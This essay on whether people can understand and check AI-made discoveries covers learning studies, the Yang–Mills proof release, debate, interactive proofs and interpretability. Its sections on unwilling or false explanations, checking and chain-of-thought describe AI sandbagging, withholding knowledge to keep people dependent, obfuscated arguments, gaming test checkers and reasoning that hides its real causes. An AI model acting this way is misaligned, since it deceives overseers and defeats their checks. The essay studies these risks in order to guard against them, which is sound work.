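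A pleasant, fluent explanation can leave people feeling that they understand when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people easily overestimate their understanding even without a teacher. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in detail how the devices work. After trying to explain, people rated their understanding lower.

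An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey found a similar gap with AI (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their notes and textbooks. Those who used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and avoided giving away the answer did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had only had notes and textbooks, but didn't think they had done worse. The students who had been given hints did about as well as the notes-and-textbooks group, but thought they had done better.

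The newest evidence, from 2026, is an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, cited in Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). About fifty programmers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz. The average score was 50% with AI and 67% without. Those with the assistant understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they did not save a significant amount of time. People who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had let it write the code.

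In these studies the AI mostly helped people finish a task. Results can be much better when the aim is to teach. At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with an active, well-taught physics class. Students typically learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the tutor taught standard physics from material prepared by human experts, who also knew the right answers to the test.

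Heidari and Mohseni argue that a community understands a finding only if its members can explain it, can challenge it and reject it if necessary, and can keep doing so without relying on a particular AI. They think over-reliance on AI threatens the last two abilities most. Nobody can observe whether a scientist worked something out or was merely told it, so they would test scientists without AI help in the examinations, talks and replies to reviewers that science already uses. They would also label results as "verified" or "understood", and require any paper on an AI's discovery to state whether a human can explain why it holds.

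If only the AI understands a discovery, there may be no human who can check whether a student has learned it. The student's explanation could sound right to other people and still be wrong. If the discovery is a physical invention, students can test their understanding on the invention itself. For example, engineers who have taken a course on a superintelligence's engine could predict, without consulting the AI, what will happen if someone halves the coolant or swaps two of the valves, and then try it. The test should include changes that the course never mentioned, because students could have memorised the results of the others.

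## What if the AI does not want to explain, or explains falsely?

Nobody can take a course on a superintelligence's engine unless somebody teaches it. A willing teacher is an AI that tries to make people understand, and people might have to manage without a good explanation for four reasons:

1. No effort. The AI's developers rewarded it for finding an engine that works, and nobody rewarded it for explaining anything. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was probably a case of this, since its first readers complained of muddle, not secrecy.
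2. Withholding by the AI. It could explain the engine but chooses not to, perhaps because people who can't repair the engine will go on needing the AI.
3. False explanation. The AI gives an account that people accept, and the account is wrong.
4. Withholding by the owners. The AI explains the engine to the company that runs it, and the company keeps the explanation to itself.

Lack of effort is the easiest problem to fix, because nobody is trying to keep the reader from understanding. Developers can train the AI to write more clearly, or experts can work through its output themselves, as Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues did.

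When an AI says "I can't explain this", it is hard to tell whether it is unable or unwilling. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to do badly on certain tests unless the user supplied a password, so poor performance doesn't prove a lack of ability. Withholding an explanation can also be reasonable. A responsible chemist would not tell just anyone how to make nerve gas.

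A false explanation may do more harm than none, because people who have no explanation at least know that they should keep looking. An explanation can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an AI could describe a refrigerator's cooling cycle accurately but give the buyer the wrong idea of the machine by leaving out that one of the seals will crack in the fifteenth year.

Companies already withhold explanations as trade secrets. Governments try to discourage this with patents, which offer an inventor about twenty years of exclusive rights in return for a public description. That offer may not appeal to a company whose AI makes a new discovery every week.

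### The Yang–Mills proof

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. Outsiders could not read the proof for a month. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that the equations define a consistent quantum theory without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence.

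The text is no longer secret. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the committee reviewing the text released everything it still held on 25 November, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a harsh critic of the project, confirms in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the 1,147-page manuscript is among the files.

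The model had written its proof by 9 September, and OpenAI finished translating it into Lean on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI announced the result on 26 October along with two others. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its models' manuscripts as "raw research data" and says that the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. OpenAI published the manuscripts for the other two results at once but left the release of the physics result to a committee of five physicists, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The AI had given an explanation of sorts, which OpenAI passed on to the committee, and the committee decided to withhold it until it had checked it.

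Mathematicians objected within a day. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advises AI companies on releasing results, had surveyed mathematicians that September and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI restated the old norm that authors should understand their own arguments, and asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. In its statement on Yang–Mills, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on 27 October, AGMAI said that understanding should develop in the open. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean translation to be finished. The translation was now complete, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

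On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the proof was correct and published about a million lines of Lean code. But its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Software confirmed the steps of the proof. The physicists compared the definitions in the code with the standard ones to check whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, as Douglas and colleagues described on 3 November. The formal theorem was at first too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, much of it by Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the techniques in the 1980s. Edward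 Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the prize problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

Woit thinks the proof still does not satisfy the official problem statement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he points out that the problem statement excludes "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about the limit's properties. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem statement with Witten, sits on the committee, so its members presumably knew about this condition, but their November statement does not mention it. Woit does not dispute that the Lean code compiles, only what the theorem means. He also calls OpenAI's claim of a "unified completion of the Standard Model" fraudulent, because the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field.

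Douglas and colleagues argue that these problems justify holding such material for a short, fixed period, though they now think physicists as a whole should set the policy. Their checking was useful, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so for a month newspapers could report the claim while nobody outside could challenge the details. Secrecy was also hard to keep, since other groups were using AI to write their own explanations from the code within hours of its release, according to Woit.

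### Is checking easier than inventing?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that checks of this kind could not make a superintelligence's output safe to use if it were powerful enough to save the world. One such output would be a plan that would stop everyone from building dangerous AI. People can't carry out such a plan today, so it must rely on facts that the AI knows and they don't. Its effects would also depend on the real world, which people understand only partly. They therefore could not work out all its consequences by inspecting it, particularly if the AI wanted to fool them.

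But a check doesn't usually have to cover all the consequences. A lift inspector has to know that the lift won't fall, but not who will ride in it or what they will do upstairs.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a result is much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. His main example was AI safety research, where people wouldn't need to come up with a good idea themselves if they could recognise one that an AI offered.

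John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022). He thinks the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes partly from the study of NP problems, which by definition have solutions that are quick to check. With the halting problem, checking is harder, because anyone can write a program that runs for ever, but no method can always tell whether a given program will.

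Wentworth also gave the example of portable air conditioners. Many popular models have a single hose, which blows air from the room out of the window. Hot air from outside then leaks into the house to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air at the front of the machine and give it good reviews, because they don't know there is anything else to check. Christiano thought the leak reduced cooling by less than Wentworth supposed.

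Suppose a superintelligence designs a battery that holds three times as much energy as today's. Engineers could build a few hundred, put them behind a blast wall, and charge, crush and overheat them. Christiano's reply fits this case well. The AI may have searched billions of materials to find the design, but testing it might take two years, and engineers wouldn't need to know why it works. Wentworth's objection still applies to anything nobody thinks to test, such as whether the battery gives off a poisonous gas in seawater. But the first such accident would probably hurt few people, and engineers would then add seawater to the tests. Yudkowsky could agree with all this, since a better battery won't stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

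A dishonest designer is a bigger problem than a careless one, because it can prepare for the tests. In 2015 the American authorities announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving, when the software did not detect a test. An AI might also look for bugs in the software used to check its work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, a proof checker, has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

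Now suppose the superintelligence offers to end malaria with a *gene drive*. This is a genetic change that nearly all of a mosquito's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the mosquitoes. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou, Andrea Crisanti and colleagues at Imperial College London released mosquitoes carrying one into caged populations, which died out within 7 to 11 generations. Like the blast wall, the cages contained the danger, but they held no bats, fish or rival insects, so the test could not show the effects on them. After a release into the wild, some of those effects might take decades to appear, and nobody could recapture the mosquitoes.

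Christiano's appeal to experience is much weaker here, since most research happens where people can try something, watch it fail and start again. Wentworth's objection is more serious because people might not get a second chance to notice an unexpected effect. Yudkowsky's argument also fits well, because the gene drive would work through an ecosystem that the AI might understand far better than any biologist.

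People don't have to accept the design they get. They could insist on a gene drive that dies out after twenty generations, and try it first on a remote island. They could also reject every invention that comes without evidence they can check, though they would lose some good ones. Yudkowsky thinks nothing powerful enough would meet that standard. He gives reasons but no proof for this sweeping claim about inventions nobody has seen. Christiano's example doesn't refute the claim, though. A method for making AI honest might pass every test on weak AIs and fail on the first strong one, which would put it in the same class as the gene drive.

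### Convinced without understanding

Computer scientists have a theory of how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a much stronger prover that it doesn't trust. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which the checker asks questions that the prover can't predict.

A prover claims that two wiring diagrams, each with 500 points, are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the points would turn one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose a diagram, rearranges its points at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which diagram it came from. If the diagrams are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the arrangement of their points, the result could have come from either, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about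 one in a million. After twenty right answers, the checker can be almost certain that the diagrams differ, without having learned any specific difference between them.

A similar method works for very large sums. As a small example, let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*. Its values when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the total is 10.

1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* only, leaving *x* as an unknown. The truth is 7*x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 9. The prover has to send something that adds up to 10, such as 8*x* + 1.
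2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, so the prover must now defend the claim that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 41. It is really 36.
3. The checker asks for *f*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The truth is 16*y* + 10, which again gives too small a total, so the prover sends 21*y* + 10.
4. The checker picks *y* = 3. The prover's formula gives 73. The checker works out *f*(5, 3) directly, gets 58, and knows that the prover lied.

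Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie gets through a round only if the checker happens to pick the number where the lines cross. Adding four values directly would be quicker, but if *f* had 300 such unknowns, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values to add, and the checker would still need only 300 questions and one direct calculation. The full version uses remainders after division by a large prime. If the checker picks each number from about 10¹⁸ possibilities, the probability that a lie goes undetected is less than one in a thousand trillion.

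Carsten Lund and colleagues found this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that interactive proofs work for every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins at chess on an enlarged board, if the number of moves is suitably limited. So a superintelligence could in principle convince someone with a laptop that White wins a position, without explaining any of the moves.

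The checker must be able to write the question down exactly, but nobody knows how to turn "this gene drive will do no serious harm" into a formula.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser version for ordinary questions in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows much less than either picks the winner. Developers train the AIs to win. The researchers hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the opponent could point it out.

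In a simplified case, one AI says a bridge will carry 400 tonnes and supports this with a calculation a million lines long. Another says the calculation is wrong. The judge can't read a million lines, but can ask both AIs for the correct result at line 500,000. If their answers differ, the dispute begins in the first half of the calculation. If they match, it begins in the second. The judge keeps halving the remaining section in this way, and after about twenty questions the dispute is down to a single line, which the judge can check. This works if at least one of the AIs is honest, but two dishonest AIs can agree on a wrong answer.

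Debates between AIs have helped people choose correct answers in experiments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read, while two language models that had read them argued for different answers and quoted passages. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. But questions about an ecosystem are harder to settle with quotations than questions about a story.

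Beth Barnes and Christiano found a serious weakness in debate in 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many parts that neither side can find the flaw. For example, suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims separately that each range contains no divisor. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing a divisor, so the honest opponent knows that at least one of these smaller claims is false. But it can't tell which, because finding a divisor might take longer than the age of the universe. If it guesses, it will almost certainly attack a true claim and lose.

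The judge can't just reject every argument with too many parts to examine, because many true conclusions rest on such arguments. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but a judge who hears that a gene drive is safe for each of 100,000 species would have no comparable test.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that part. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably find a mistake in the estimates. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation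 as its opponent uses.

The proof assumes that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number does not meet that condition. If each of a million independent parts has a 99.9999% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so an error of one in a million in each estimate can reverse the conclusion. It is not yet clear how many arguments about real inventions would meet the condition.

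### Looking inside the AI

People might be able to learn what an AI knows without asking it. *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes one such plan, which Hubinger credited to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a model to predict something, such as which molecules kill bacteria, and then study its internal workings to find out what it had learned. People would then use that knowledge to do the designing themselves. Hubinger called this *microscope AI*, because the AI would be used to see patterns in the data and would never have to act in the world.

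Researchers can find out how a very small network works by studying its internal calculations. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined them with sines and cosines, a method nobody had taught it. A student of trigonometry can follow the explanation, and the researchers got it without asking the network to explain itself.

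Larger models have yielded a few scientific findings. Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University studied a model trained on proteins and found a signal inside it that responded to a known pattern called the Nudix box. The signal also responded to a protein whose database entry didn't list the pattern, and its presence was confirmed in another database. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA from blood. They reported that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they believe nobody had used for this disease before, and that a much simpler test based on these clues worked on a separate group of patients. This is an early result from a company with a commercial interest in the method. It also shows which clues the model uses, but not why the disease would change the lengths.

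Researchers similarly extracted chess concepts from inside AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. All these cases involve single patterns or small calculations. Nobody has extracted a whole design, along with the reasons for it, from a large model.

Pierucci and colleagues, who suspect that models use some concepts people don't have, point out that most of these methods start from a human idea and look for it in the model. A researcher who searches for "deception" needs examples labelled as deceptive, so tends to miss whatever has no label. A newer technique, the natural-language autoencoder, doesn't require researchers to choose a label beforehand. One program describes a model's internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. If the rebuilt state is very different, the description has left something out. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that,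 at least in an idealised model, there are more possible distinctions among internal states than finite descriptions. Like Yampolskiy's argument about compression, this doesn't show that any real model uses a distinction that can't be described, and they accept that only experiments can settle that.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is much easier to read than their internal computation, but it may not match that computation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One set of signals estimated the size of the answer, while another determined its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The model probably wasn't lying. It had learned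 from human writing how people explain sums, and had learned separately how to do them.

In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions, such as a note claiming that a certain option was correct. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These are old models, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the results mean that a sensible-looking chain of reasoning is not, by itself, good evidence of how an AI reached its design.

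As a safeguard, developers can compare the AI's explanation with its internal workings and investigate any mismatch. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that if they then train the AI until the mismatches stop appearing, they may be teaching it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. They would do better to use the comparison only for testing, not for training.

People can also study the invention directly, as biologists did when they worked out how halicin kills bacteria. Even an untrustworthy AI's explanation is useful because it suggests experiments. If the AI says that a battery lasts because of a thin film on one electrode, engineers can scrape off the film and see whether the battery wears out sooner. To escape detection, a false explanation would have to predict the result of any experiment someone might run, which is much harder than sounding plausible.

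### Use it now, or understand it first?

None of these methods is certain to produce an explanation. People may eventually have an invention that passes every test they can think of but that nobody understands, and they can then either use it anyway or wait.

People can die while others wait for an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding them, and operating on patients awake in the meantime would have been cruel. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. Their paper defends human understanding, yet they say most people would use the oracle's answers, and should. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that attempts at human understanding might only slow an AI's progress, though they ultimately argue for theories that people can test. And if some inventions have no short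 explanation, people who insisted on one before using them would wait for ever.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, describes what people would lose by not waiting (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). Scientists who understand a theory can find its errors, extend it by analogy, connect it with other fields, and tell where it stops working. If a theory merely predicts well, they might need an AI to do all of this and to explain the theory to them, and he sees no obvious way out of that dependence. Shalyt and colleagues add that when a model that only turns inputs into outputs goes wrong, its users can retrain it but can't tell which of its assumptions was false.

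Small risks also build up when people base one invention on another. If each of a hundred inventions has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 63%. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want people to disclose when an argument relies on a result nobody understands. They would prioritize explaining results that many others depend on, or whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. They would let a society skip understanding a result in a real emergency if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, researchers disclose what they have skipped, and the results get priority for study afterwards.

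Whether to use an invention before understanding it depends heavily on how it could fail. Suppose a treatment would save a million lives a year but take ten years to understand. Waiting that long would mean ten million more deaths. If a hidden fault could kill a billion people, and understanding the treatment would certainly reveal the fault, waiting is worthwhile once the chance of such a fault exceeds 1%. If study would reveal it only half the time, the threshold is 2%. But if doctors would notice the fault after 10,000 deaths and stop the treatment, more people would die from waiting than from the fault, even if the fault were certain to exist.

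This favours using the battery as soon as it passes its tests. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise allow a treatment that has succeeded in clinical trials to be used first and explained later. Their rule works less well for the gene drive, because no trial can show how a whole continent's wildlife will respond over fifty years. The explanation is the only source of warning, so it has to come before the gene drive is used.

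It may be hard to persuade everyone to wait. A country that refuses to use technology it can't understand might face another that does use it, and that has a lead like the one today's United States would have over sixteenth-century Britain. And if one country releases its gene drive early, the mosquitoes will cross the border into neighbours that chose to wait.
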